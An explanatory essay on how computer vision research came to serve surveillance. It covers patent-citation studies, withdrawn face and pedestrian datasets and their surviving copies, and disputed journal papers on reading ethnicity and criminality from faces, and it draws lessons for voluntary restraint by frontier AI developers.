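# Computer Vision's Record on Surveillance and What It Suggests about Voluntary Restraint in Frontier AI

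## How image-recognition research came to serve surveillance

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, where the kerb is, or whose face is in a photograph. Its methods are used in phones, hospitals, cars and security cameras. Since about 2018, critics have accused the researchers who develop these methods of enabling surveillance. Some researchers responded with voluntary restraint, which means choosing not to build, publish, release or sell something when no law forbids it. They withdrew datasets of faces, wrote ethics rules for their conferences, and in a few cases stopped their research. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, now make similar promises in published safety frameworks. How long the promises in computer vision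 lasted is imperfect evidence of how long the newer ones will last.

### One method, many uses

The number of people available to watch the screens used to limit camera surveillance. Waelen (2023), in *Computer vision, surveillance, and social control*, describes how computer vision removes that limit by monitoring the footage in a guard's place and extracting more from it than a guard could.

Surveillance relies mostly on a few image-recognition tasks. Face recognition matches an image of a face to a known identity or to another image of the same person. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares a face with a single stored one, and a police search compares it with a database. Person re-identification finds the same person again in footage from other cameras, usually by body and clothing. It can pick out a woman in a red coat at a shop's entrance and again near the tills, even if her name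 is unknown and her face isn't clearly visible. Crowd counting estimates how many people are in a picture. A shopping centre can use it to decide how many tills to open, and Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, note that it can also be used to monitor protests.

Researchers compare methods for such tasks on a benchmark, a shared dataset with a scoring rule. Market-1501, a benchmark for re-identification, holds images of people from six cameras at a supermarket. Methods are scored on how often they match a picture of one person to pictures of the same person from the other cameras. Accuracy rose a good deal between 2014 and 2019, then levelled off at about 95%.

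Acharya and colleagues, who did their count for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, looked at the most cited re-identification paper of 2019. Most of the progress seemed to come from general-purpose ways of training neural networks (programs that learn a task from examples), and less from anything specific to tracking people. A researcher who finds a better way to train a network to tell dog breeds apart may therefore improve the tracking of pedestrians without knowing it.

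The same detector, which draws a box around every person in a video frame, can be used by a shop, a car or a police force. A shop can count the boxes to count its shoppers, and a car can brake when a box lies in its path. Police can add re-identification to link the boxes from camera to camera and trace a dissident's route through a city, then use face recognition to find the person's name. Research that serves both beneficial and harmful ends is usually called dual use.

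*Imagining machine vision*, a study of how Chinese AI companies present their products, describes a promotional video in which the company CloudWalk offers face recognition, crowd counting and person re-identification together to customers in finance, security, transport and education. Such tools are becoming more general. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union writes that most commercial surveillance cameras already have some video analysis built in, but that the older kind detects only a narrow set of objects that its makers laboriously trained it to recognize. Newer vision-language models take instructions in ordinary words.

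Even research meant to reduce bias can serve surveillance. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) reconstructs a contest at a 2020 conference workshop, in which 151 participants tried to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour. AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company, paid for the prizes and labelled the images. Its main clients include Israeli authorities, and its systems operate across the Occupied Palestinian Territory. Face recognition is less accurate on people who are not white, so a company whose customers monitor Palestinians has a commercial interest in fairness research.

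### Following papers into patents

Stories like this don't show how common the pattern is. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) set out to measure it in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, and *Nature* published a revised version of their study in June 2025. They collected more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's leading conference, from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Patents are useful here because they are public and have to describe what an invention is for.

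A team of six then read 100 of the papers, all from 2010 or later, and 100 patents that cite them. For each document they recorded the most specific kind of human data that the technology targets:

| Target | Papers (of 100) | Patents (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, mostly faces | 35 | 27 |
| Whole bodies | 36 | 38 |
| "Human spaces" such as homes, offices and streets | 18 | 16 |
| Other personal traces | 1 | 5 |
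| Unspecified ("images", "objects") | 9 | 13 |
| Only things that are not human | 1 | 1 |

By this reading, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extract data about humans. According to the press release reprinted in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, the *Nature* version gives the same figures. The preprint's headline figure was 90% for papers and patents together, but the counts in the table come to 88%. Of all 200 documents, 68% extract data about bodies and body parts.

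The team searched the full collection by computer, counting a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of 57 indicator words and phrases they had drawn up. Among papers cited by any patent, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. Most of that increase comes from the growth of patenting as a whole, since the number of papers cited by any patent grew 3.5-fold while the surveillance share grew 1.6-fold.

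The practice was spread across many institutions. Of those with at least ten papers cited by patents, 74% had most of those papers used in surveillance patents. Trinity College Dublin, where the co-author Abeba Birhane works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the top producers. This is discouraging for a norm of restraint, because no small group could have cut off the supply of research by refusing to take part.

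### What the figures can bear

Kalluri and colleagues measured something narrower than the Scimex headline's claim that most computer vision research is for spying on people. Every paper in their hand-read sample had been cited by a patent, so the 90% figure describes research that somebody found commercially interesting and is not direct evidence about the rest. Extracting data about humans is also not the same as spying on them. The team defined surveillance broadly, as gathering or attending to data that one can connect to other persons, and that definition includes a car's pedestrian detector. Garcia and Katirai prefer a definition that requires actual or potential harm, coercion or control. Much of the disagreement about the field's responsibility comes from the difference between these two definitions.

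Some evidence supports the broad definition against this objection. Luca Soldaini, another co-author, pointed out in 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that police have requested footage from self-driving cars as evidence. The annotators looked for technology that gives people full control of the data about them, and found none in 200 documents. Some documents also conceal their human subjects. One paper on classifying objects never mentions people in its text, but the tiny print in its first figure includes the classes "person" and "person sitting".

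The category of human spaces is the weakest part of the hand count. It included a paper on dividing a scene into objects because the example picture showed an office. Without that category, the share falls to 72% of papers and 70% of patents, which is still a large majority.

The indicator words are a bigger worry because a single occurrence anywhere in a patent is enough for it to count, and the list includes not only "surveillance" and "license plate" but also "ad", "hand", "face", "man", "office", "street" and "recommend". As the team describes the rule, a patent on medical scans would count if its text contained the phrase "on the other hand". The team read ten patents for each word and dropped misleading words such as "store", which usually meant computer memory. But a word that misleads one time in ten would pass such a check without a single error about a third of the time, and with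 57 entries the errors add up. Two other limits would lower the count, since the search could read only the abstracts of some patents and the citation data missed about a fifth of the links between papers and patents.

The rise from 50% to 79% is probably more reliable than either figure alone, since a poorly chosen keyword would inflate the figures for both decades. But the rise could still be misleading, because "social network" and "ad" were bound to become more common as business moved online, and vocabulary can change for reasons that have little to do with what researchers build. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that "facial recognition" became about half as frequent in the titles and abstracts of computer science papers between 2014–2017 and 2019–2023, while "surveillance" became 17% more frequent. Researchers may have done less work on faces, or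 they may have changed their wording.

Finally, companies patent things they never sell, and a citation in a patent may only acknowledge background. For example, Supracite's *Flock Safety* (2026), a draft analysis of patents held by the American camera company Flock, discusses a patent that describes an investigation using face matching. The company says that its search product works without face recognition.

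There is plenty of evidence of actual use, but it has to come from other sources. Acharya and colleagues cite reports that Chinese security forces use face recognition to monitor 13 million Uyghurs. IBA Global Insight's *The evolution of surveillance technology* reports that Myanmar's military junta has used AI surveillance to target dissidents, some of it bought from Western companies. Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026) lists face recognition among the tools that governments use on migrants and asylum seekers, both at borders and inside countries. None of these reports traces a deployed system to a particular paper. Together with the patents, they support the more limited conclusion that the field's mainstream research is routinely about people, that inventors routinely build on it, and that governments use this kind of technology for repression. Nobody has measured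 what share of the research has contributed to that use.

### Why another count gives 5.5%

Acharya and colleagues reached a very different figure, classifying about 14,000 (5.5%) of roughly 260,000 English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 as surveillance research. The share hardly changed over those years.

The two studies counted different things. Acharya and colleagues started from all computer vision papers, whereas Kalluri and colleagues hand-read only patent-cited papers from one elite conference. Acharya and colleagues used a language model to screen titles and abstracts, and they counted a paper only if it named one of six tasks: face recognition, person re-identification, action recognition, emotion recognition, crowd counting, or detecting attempts to fool face recognition systems. They left out vehicle tracking, as well as general-purpose tasks such as detecting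 objects or cleaning up noisy images, even though these help surveillance too. General-purpose tasks appeared in about half of the papers from 2019. If they had added broad terms such as "video surveillance", the total would still have been under 7%.

The 5.5% figure is an estimate, conservative by the researchers' own account, of how much research is openly about recognising and monitoring people. The patent study is closer to an estimate of how much commercially useful research could contribute to surveillance. Garcia and Katirai examined sponsorship instead. They found documented military ties for 29% of 469 companies and institutes that sponsored the three main vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, and surveillance ties for another 15%. Sponsors may have come to recruit staff, so their ties prove nothing about any given paper.

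The gap between the counts matters more for restraint than either number does. Researchers could decline to work on the six named tasks and leave most of the field untouched, but that would be enough only if surveillance depended on those tasks alone. The supermarket benchmark suggests that it draws on general methods. If so, declining to work on faces withholds only part of what a surveillance company needs, and withholding the rest would mean giving up much of computer vision.

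### When a norm of restraint has held

Birhane has urged researchers to consider conscientious objection and to act together to cancel surveillance projects. A few have taken milder steps on their own. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) introduces a benchmark for finding a particular object across many images. In the ethics statement, the researchers warn that the same matching could be used to trace a building or a vehicle across the web. They released the data for evaluation only and included no identifiers of people. *ReGraph* (2026), a study of how brains and networks recognise actions, includes a similar warning about monitoring workers and limits its model to 33 kinds of hand movement.

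A norm of restraint goes beyond these single decisions by single teams. It is a public expectation, shared by a group or adopted by a company for itself, that its members will forgo something they could do. The same five questions apply to each norm in computer vision and at the frontier developers.

- What exactly did the researchers or the company promise?
- What did keeping the promise cost them, in money, careers, customers or scientific results?
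- Did they follow it when it became inconvenient?
- Who else could supply what they declined to provide?
- Where does the promise stand in 2026?

Substitution occurs when others supply what one researcher or company declines to provide. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), an audit of whether a chatbot helps with surveillance requests, acknowledges that a skilled surveillance engineer would probably manage without the chatbot's help. Because of substitution, a researcher or company can keep a promise to hold back without making any difference to the people under the cameras.

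The answers lead to one of three verdicts. A norm has held if its makers still state it and mostly follow it, even though doing so requires a sacrifice. It has eroded if they still state it but have narrowed it, or if people often ignore it. It is abandoned if they have withdrawn it. "Held" requires a sacrifice because a promise not to do something nobody wanted to do is easy to keep, and reveals little about what will happen once a large customer or a rival's success makes it harder to keep.

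## Withdrawn face and pedestrian datasets

In the spring of 2019, Microsoft, Duke University and Stanford University each took down a dataset of images of people that it had been giving to anyone who wanted to train or test a computer vision system. They removed the datasets after Adam Harvey, a researcher in Berlin, and the technologist Jules LaPlace documented who was using them. Withdrawing a dataset is a modest form of restraint, because its creators have already supplied it for years. But researchers usually name their datasets in their papers, so others could later measure the withdrawals' effect.

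### Where the images came from

Microsoft built MS-Celeb-1M, the largest of the three, to address a shortage of public data. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) noted in *MS-Celeb-1M* that Facebook and Google had private face collections far bigger than anything open to universities. The Microsoft team ranked the people in Freebase, a public database of facts, by how often they appeared on the web, and kept the top million. It gathered about 10 million photographs of the first 100,000 people without asking them, some twenty times as many photographs as the next largest public dataset held.

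For the other 900,000, Microsoft released only names, which other teams could use to look for pictures. *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021) describes how researchers from a laboratory shared by the Chinese face recognition company SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong searched for the names and added about 7 million images of 285,000 more people.

Microsoft called all one million people on the list celebrities, but by Guo and colleagues' own figures, more than 90% of them appeared in fewer than 30 web documents each. The photographs show the better-known tenth, which still includes people not usually called celebrities. Harvey found 798 people in that group whose Wikipedia descriptions include the word "journalist". Microsoft also distributed 107 images of the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and 104 of the filmmaker Laura Poitras, both known as critics of mass surveillance.

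DukeMTMC is a video dataset named for multi-target, multi-camera tracking, which means following many people at once as they pass from one camera's view into another's. On one day in March 2014, eight cameras on the Duke campus filmed about 2,000 people, mostly students walking between classes. Ristani, Solera and colleagues (2016) published the footage in *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking*, with funding from the National Science Foundation and the US Army Research Office. The team had put up posters at the entrances to the filmed area with contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased, but nobody asked for this.

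Brainwash is much smaller, with 11,917 images. Stanford researchers took them from a webcam that a San Francisco café of the same name streamed online, and used them to train a program that finds people's heads in a crowded room. Most of the faces are too blurry to make out, according to The Stanford Daily's *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions* (2020). So only Microsoft had set out to advance face recognition. The other two teams were working on finding and following people, which surveillance systems also need to do.

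### Who was using them

In *Origins and Endpoints*, Harvey (2021) explains how the project traced the datasets' users. It collected the papers that cited each dataset, and people then read them to check whether the researchers must have downloaded the images. Papers did not count if they only mentioned the dataset in passing or used a model that somebody else had trained on it. The project then mapped the papers by the institutions their researchers listed.

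The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) reported that 143 of the verified citations for DukeMTMC (47.8%) came from China and 57 from the United States. The users included four Chinese companies, CloudWalk, Hikvision, Megvii and SenseTime. A New York Times article on the tracking of Uyghurs had named all four among the suppliers of face recognition to Chinese police. Two Chinese military academies had also used the footage.

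Harvey and LaPlace found the same kinds of users for the other datasets. IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi, SenseTime and Megvii had used MS-Celeb-1M. Researchers affiliated with Microsoft had used it in a joint paper with China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university. Researchers from that university had also used the café images in two projects.

The United States was also involved. Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) lists work that the US Department of Homeland Security supported or carried out, and remarks that Chinese companies used the footage for technically the same reasons as everyone else. All of them used it for its stated purpose of speeding up progress in tracking people across cameras.

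A paper can show that a company tested a method on the data, but not that a camera in Xinjiang uses software trained on footage of Duke students. Companies seldom publish what they train their products on, so citations probably miss much of the practical use. MegaFace, a set of 4.7 million faces that the University of Washington assembled from Flickr photographs, gives an idea of how much. The New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill learned through a public records request that its users included the Turkish police, the Danish national police and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman.

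### When the datasets came down, and why

The Financial Times reported on Harvey and LaPlace's findings in April 2019, and the removals followed within about two months. Only Duke's removal has a firm date. Michael Schoenfeld, a vice president of the university, told The Duke Chronicle that the website came down on 25 April.

Accounts differ on when Microsoft removed its dataset. Roberts (2019), in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*, writes that the company boasted of its collection "until April", and later studies also give April. Harvey's page on the dataset gives May in one update and April in another. The site was gone by 28 May, so Microsoft removed it between the newspaper's April report and that day. Stanford took Brainwash down by 2 June, probably in May, since The Stanford Daily puts the removal a month after the Financial Times mentioned the dataset.

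Duke gave the fullest explanation. Its institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on human subjects before it starts, had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data only on request. The team filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Carlo Tomasi, the professor who supervised the work, admitted both departures in a letter to The Duke Chronicle, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), and apologised to everyone in the footage. He added that he had never worked on face recognition and had no interest in identifying anyone.

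The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set* (2019) reprints the two explanations Microsoft gave the Financial Times for the removal: an employee who had since left had been running the site, and "the research challenge is over". The challenge was over, but Microsoft's contest page, *MS-Celeb-1M* (2016), records that the latest challenges finished at a conference in 2017, so the end of the contest doesn't explain a removal in 2019. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, suspected that lawyers had become nervous about European data protection law. Microsoft said it knew of no such problem. The University of Washington also pointed to a finished challenge when it stopped distributing MegaFace in 2020.

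Stanford gave the least explanation for its withdrawal. The catalogue entry for Stewart's *Brainwash dataset* (2015) now records only that it was removed "at the request of the depositor". A spokesperson told The Stanford Daily that federal research rules did not require consent for existing images from the public domain, and that the café's owners, not the researchers, had installed the camera. The university doesn't track how others use research materials once they are public.

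Duke admitted to breaking its own procedures, but Microsoft and Stanford did not admit any wrongdoing. None of the three said they withdrew their datasets because the
 images helped surveillance companies, and none asked people who already had the images to stop using them. If Tomasi's team had filmed indoors and shared the footage only on request, it would have followed the approved protocol, but surveillance companies could still have requested the footage.

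### The Princeton count

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied what happened next to the two most cited withdrawn datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. They also studied Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 face benchmark that remained available. They listed each dataset's derivatives, meaning the datasets and trained models that others had made from it. They then collected the papers that cited the original or a well-known derivative, and found 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M, 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 7,732 for LFW.

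Peng read a sample of 946 papers and recorded which data each had actually used. The sample covered about 20% of the papers for each withdrawn dataset, and 400 papers for LFW. Among the papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, he found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC:

| What the 2020 papers used | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 11 | 1 |
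| A dataset made from it | 17 | 72 |
| A model trained on it | 26 | 0 |
| Total in the sample | 54 | 73 |
| Estimate for all collected papers | about 270 | about 365 |

Peng read one paper in five, so the last row multiplies the uses he found by five to estimate the totals for the full collection (54 × 5 = 270 and 73 × 5 = 365). Sampling error could move either estimate by several dozen.

The true totals are probably higher, partly because the team collected its papers in December 2020, before the search engine had indexed the whole year. When they repeated the search the following August, the first collection turned out to have contained 8% fewer papers from 2020 for MS-Celeb-1M and 3% fewer for DukeMTMC. They also searched only for derivatives with at least 100 citations, so they missed papers that cited only less-cited derivatives. Some papers described their data too vaguely for the team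 to identify it. The team also could not detect companies that used the images without publishing anything.

The count gives a minimum for continued use of the datasets, but not for the number of researchers who knowingly ignored a withdrawal. A paper that appeared in early 2020 may have been under review when the datasets were withdrawn, and some researchers may never have heard the news.

### How the data survived

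When Microsoft deleted MS-Celeb-1M, other people already had copies, so the photographs stayed in circulation. In June 2019 the collection reappeared on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, where people could download it without accepting any terms. Harvey counted 44 downloads by 10 June, and later hundreds.

A withdrawn photograph may also remain in datasets built from the original. When Peng and colleagues checked, five datasets derived from MS-Celeb-1M still offered its images. Some had fewer mislabelled faces, which made them more useful than the original. Another, Racial Faces in the Wild, sorts faces into four racial groups so that researchers can test for bias. Its creators sorted them with software from Megvii, which meant sending the faces to one of the companies whose use of the data had caused the alarm. In autumn 2019, the organisers of a face recognition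 contest at a major vision conference distributed cropped faces from MS-Celeb-1M, and the Chinese companies Huawei and DeepGlint funded the prizes.

Training a model on a dataset of photographs produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The model works without the photographs, so deleting every copy of the dataset would leave it as capable as before. Peng and colleagues found 21 collections of code on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 of them were still available after the dataset was withdrawn. A frontier developer that releases a model with open weights has the same difficulty if it later decides to withdraw the model.

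Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research and had forbidden people to pass on the data or anything derived from it, but only three of the 21 collections kept the non-commercial term. Nine carried standard licences that permit commercial use, and the other nine had no licence. Peng and colleagues count all 18 as releases under commercial licences, which is an overstatement for the unlicensed nine, because publishing something without a licence doesn't clearly give anyone permission to sell it. A company that downloaded a model from any of the 18 would probably not have learned of Microsoft's restriction. In one of the online discussions that the team collected, a programmer wrote that nearly everyone assumes data licences don't extend to trained models, since it would be "extremely inconvenient if they did".

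Peng and colleagues could find no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC dataset and no available model trained on it, but the data survived through derivatives. Other researchers had cut the individual pedestrians out of the video to make DukeMTMC-ReID, a benchmark for person re-identification. As far as the team could tell, software could do all of this cutting, so it took little work. DukeMTMC-ReID became far more popular than the original, accounting for 63 of the 73 uses in the sample, and stayed online after Duke closed its site. In this case, the non-commercial licence did carry over to all four derivatives still available. It did little to limit surveillance, because police forces and armies are not commercial users.

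### Withdrawal without a notice

Researchers could keep using the data because copies survived, and they did so partly because nobody had clearly asked them to stop. Tomasi's apology appeared in a student newspaper, while the web address where people went for the footage returned only an error. Peng and colleagues found Reddit posts from people looking for the missing datasets. One person was writing a thesis on re-identification and was stuck because the papers in the field all seemed to use DukeMTMC. Another mentioned the privacy investigation and asked where else to download the video.

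Microsoft did not stick to its withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M. In November 2019, months after the site had closed, a researcher at Microsoft Research co-wrote a paper that used it to train a system for analysing facial movements. Harvey found that the project had also put a smaller version of the dataset back online.

Tiny Images shows that a clearer withdrawal was possible. Its creators had published about 80 million very small pictures from the web. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that the collection had offensive labels and included people without their consent. The creators took it down and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. A reviewer who saw Tiny Images used in a later paper could cite that request. The team behind LFW took a weaker step, keeping the dataset online and adding a warning in 2019 that good results on it don't make a system fit for commercial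 use. The warning has no legal force, and Peng and colleagues found four companies that advertised their LFW scores.

In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022), Luccioni, Corry and colleagues tried to turn the better practice into a standard procedure. They proposed that creators who withdraw a dataset explain the risks behind the decision, plan for the effects on people who rely on the data, set a timeline, offer a way to appeal and decide what happens to the data afterwards. Conferences and journals would check submissions for withdrawn datasets, and a central repository would record every change of status.

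The student on Reddit could have used such a repository to learn quickly that the footage was gone and why. It could also address an objection to simple deletion raised by the researchers Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, that if a dataset vanishes, nobody can examine the systems that learned from it. However, the framework does nothing about torrents or trained models, and it doesn't affect companies that never submit papers. Its effect depends on whoever checks submissions, and CVPR has since adopted a rule on withdrawn datasets.

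Re-identification researchers kept using withdrawn footage for years. Li, Sun and Li's *CLIP-ReID* (2023) and Hu, Wang and Liu's *PersonViT* (2024) both report scores on DukeMTMC-ReID, alongside the supermarket benchmark Market-1501. A new method has to beat older ones, and the older ones have published scores on DukeMTMC-ReID. Researchers who leave it out lose those comparisons and may have to explain the omission to a reviewer, but they have rarely had to justify including it.

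Withdrawal has held in the narrow sense that neither Duke nor Stanford has resumed distributing its images. But it eroded almost at once as a norm for the field. Researchers could now get the images without the creators, and in Microsoft's case even the creators' colleagues kept using them.

### Replacing the data

Some researchers have looked for data that nobody would need to withdraw, such as images of invented people. Bae and colleagues (2023), working with Microsoft, built *DigiFace-1M* from faces rendered with the kind of graphics software that film studios use. A model trained only on these faces scored 96.17% on LFW, compared with 91.93% for an earlier method based on synthetic images and above 99% for the best models trained on real photographs. The team closed most of the gap with the real-photograph models by adding a smaller number of real faces, few enough that one could reasonably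 get consent for them.

Synthetic faces do not always avoid the original problem, because many come from generators trained on photographs of real people. A common source of these photographs is Flickr Faces High Quality, a dataset that Nvidia researchers assembled from Flickr. Harvey lists it among the datasets built from photographs whose owners had not agreed to this use.

Researchers can also ask permission. Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw. Developers can use the images to test whether their systems work equally well for different groups. For pedestrians, Davila and colleagues (2023) built *MEVID*, a re-identification benchmark, from footage of actors who spent three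 weeks performing scripted scenes at a closed site. It serves much the same purpose as DukeMTMC, which used footage of students who did not know they were being filmed.

A third protection is to blur faces before releasing the footage. Dietlmeier and colleagues tested this in *How Important Are Faces for Person Re-Identification?* (2020) on several existing benchmarks, including DukeMTMC-ReID. Accuracy barely fell, and training on the blurred images recovered the loss. They concluded that researchers can protect the people in a dataset with almost no loss of performance. However, a system trained on blurred footage can still follow a stranger through a city about as well as one trained on the original.

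All of these measures address the complaint that people in the dataset never agreed to take part. Consent to collection does not address a second complaint, from people whom police or companies later track with the finished system. The actors in *MEVID* knew what they were doing, but the footage comes from a project that an American intelligence research agency funded to improve the automatic analysis of security video. If a government uses the resulting methods to follow a protester, the actors' consent does not protect the protester. Better fairness testing can also serve surveillance companies, as the AnyVision contest showed.

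Consent could in principle do more than this if participants agreed only to certain uses. Some of the Duke students might have accepted a study of motion in video but refused to help a military academy. But such a condition has to stay attached to the data wherever it is used, and most of the models trained on MS-Celeb-1M no longer carried that dataset's conditions.

Asking permission restrains the field mainly by making data expensive. FHIBE has about a thousandth as many images as MS-Celeb-1M, enough to test a face recognition system but far too few to train a competitive one from scratch. Synthetic faces remove that limit, since a developer can generate as many as the computing budget allows without asking anyone's permission.

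## Journal papers on ethnicity and criminality from faces

Duke, Microsoft and Stanford withdrew images that other people had already copied. Publishers have more power, at least in principle, because they can refuse a paper before it circulates. They can also retract a published paper to warn readers not to rely on it. In 2019 and 2020, researchers pressed two large academic publishers, Wiley and Springer Nature, to act against papers that claimed to read ethnicity or criminality from a face. These critics worried most about what police would do with such research, while the publishers mostly looked at whether the studies had consent and ethics approval and whether the results were sound.

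### The Dalian photographs

In August 2018, one of Wiley's data-mining journals published "Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition", by four researchers in China and Wanquan Liu of Curtin University in Australia. Coda Story reported that the team took more than 7,000 photographs of 300 students at Dalian Minzu University, a Chinese university for ethnic minorities. The students were Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean, with 100 from each group.

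The team wanted to know which parts of a face best predict a person's ethnic group. *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, an investigation by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, reports that the best region covered the eyes, nose and mouth and was 78% accurate. Guessing among three groups of equal size would be right a third of the time. But the students posed in ideal lighting, and each belonged to one of the three groups. A police camera in most Chinese cities would mainly record Han Chinese, whom the study left out, so the 78% is a poor guide to how well the method would work on a street.

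The team also found that these regions helped only with recognising ethnicity, not with general face recognition. The paper differs from research on general-purpose methods because a method that only sorts people by ethnicity has few customers besides police forces. The researchers suggested that it might help anthropologists. They also wrote, in a passage quoted by The Jakarta Post (2021), that face recognition had "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security". The Chinese government funded the study.

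Few people noticed the paper until May 2019, when Os Keyes, a doctoral student, tweeted about how much recent computer vision research tried to recognise Uyghurs. Chinese police already had such tools. IPVM had found Huawei, Megvii, Dahua and Hikvision offering cameras or software that detect Uyghur faces, sometimes with an automatic alert. Coda Story found no evidence that police or surveillance companies had used the Dalian results. The case against the paper therefore depended on its foreseeable use, and a retraction would not have taken anything away from the police.

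### Three notices and no retraction

The journal's editor-in-chief, Witold Pedrycz, responded in 2019 that the paper had undergone a stringent editorial process, and that neither the editors nor Wiley supported malicious uses of it. Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, began pressing for a retraction that year. Wiley rejected the critics' request in November, writing that the article was "about a specific technology, not any application of that technology", and that research on faces benefits from "expanding beyond white, Caucasian subjects".

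The second argument comes from the debate about fairness, where it has some merit because more varied photographs help a system tell Asian faces apart. But the Dalian team was labelling people by ethnic group rather than telling individuals apart, and a more accurate label doesn't help a Uyghur student unlock her phone. The first argument fails for a similar reason, because recognising ethnicity is both the technology and the application.

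Wiley did act in September 2020, on narrower grounds, by attaching an *Expression of Concern* (2020), which warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. The authors had told the journal that they collected the photographs in 2014, but images from the same set had apparently turned up in a paper from 2010, and in another whose authors gave the date as 2012. One figure also seemed to come from an earlier article without permission or citation. Wiley did not mention Uyghurs, police or consent.

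Curtin University went further, finding in a letter of August 2021 that Liu had breached the Australian research code because he had neither the students' informed consent nor the required ethics approval. Times Higher Education describes the finding a little more cautiously, as a failure to provide evidence of either. Liu had refused to answer some of the investigators' questions, and had resigned and moved to Sun Yat-sen University in China. The BBC reported in *Australia's Curtin University wants 'unethical' AI study retracted* that Curtin condemned the use of AI for ethnic profiling that harms people and asked Wiley to retract the paper. The university told Ross, in *Chinese facial recognition scholar ‘ignored questions, went home’*, that it had asked "multiple times".

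Wiley had documents from the Chinese side to counter this. Moreau passed them to IPVM, which found them weak. The consent form was undated and unsigned, and didn't tell students that the research was about identifying their ethnicity. The letter of approval from Dalian Minzu University was dated two months after the authors submitted the study to Wiley, and so after they had taken the photographs.

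Wiley promised to look at the matter again, and in January 2022 it published a note under the paper's title, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022). The note states that Curtin had not approved or endorsed the research, that Wiley had removed Liu's affiliation with the university, and that the authors did have approval from Dalian. In March 2024, a *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024) added a 2012 master's thesis to the list of places where the photographs had appeared. As far as the public record shows, Wiley never retracted the paper.

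The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association and large publisher, reached a different result on another paper that used the same collection of faces. Its journal *IEEE Access* retracted the paper because the database had been deleted and the authors did not respond when asked whether the students had consented. The students were in the same position in both cases, but only the Wiley authors had produced any documents, a form and a letter.

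### The Harrisburg paper

In early May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could "predict if someone is a criminal" from a photograph of their face, with 80% accuracy and no racial bias. The university said the software was meant to help law enforcement prevent crime. One of the researchers, Jonathan Korn, had been a New York police officer. The university took the announcement down after heavy criticism, then republished the same text. VentureBeat reported that, according to the university, the paper on the software was due to appear in a Springer book series.

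A group of researchers calling itself the Coalition for Critical Technology answered with an open letter to Springer. 1,700 academics had signed it by the time the BBC published *Facial recognition to 'predict criminals' sparks row over AI bias*. Their central argument was that no collection of photographs records who has committed crimes, only whom the police arrested or the courts convicted. They cited many studies showing that the American legal system treats people of colour more harshly than white people in similar situations. A program trained on these records partly learns whom the police pick out, and higher accuracy would only make it better at repeating their choices.

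This also undermines the claim of "no racial bias". If the researchers meant that the program made errors equally often for each race, they measured those errors against the same biased records. Legal IT Insider quotes the signatories' conclusion that the category of "criminality" is itself racially biased.

Even with perfect records, 80% accuracy would be far too low for identifying criminals. Suppose one person in a hundred is a criminal, and the program correctly classifies 80% of criminals and 80% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it would flag 800 of the 1,000 criminals and 19,800 of the 99,000 others, so about 96% of the people it flagged would be innocent.

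According to IFLScience, the coalition also compared the paper to phrenology and physiognomy, which claimed to read character from skulls and faces and which officials used to justify harsh policing of poor and non-white people. The signatories wrote that publication by a major publisher would lend such work legitimacy. They wanted Springer to drop the paper, condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and admit that it had encouraged such research in the past. They also asked all publishers to refuse similar studies in future.

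Springer replied that it had never accepted the paper. The authors had submitted it to a conference whose proceedings Springer was going to publish. The series editor decided to reject it on 16 June after peer review, and told the authors on 22 June. By this account, the letter came out too late to have caused the rejection. The earlier criticism might have contributed, since it had been public for six weeks, but Springer kept the reviews confidential. Outsiders couldn't check the 80% figure either. MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020) reports that the university and one of the paper's authors both refused to provide a copy.

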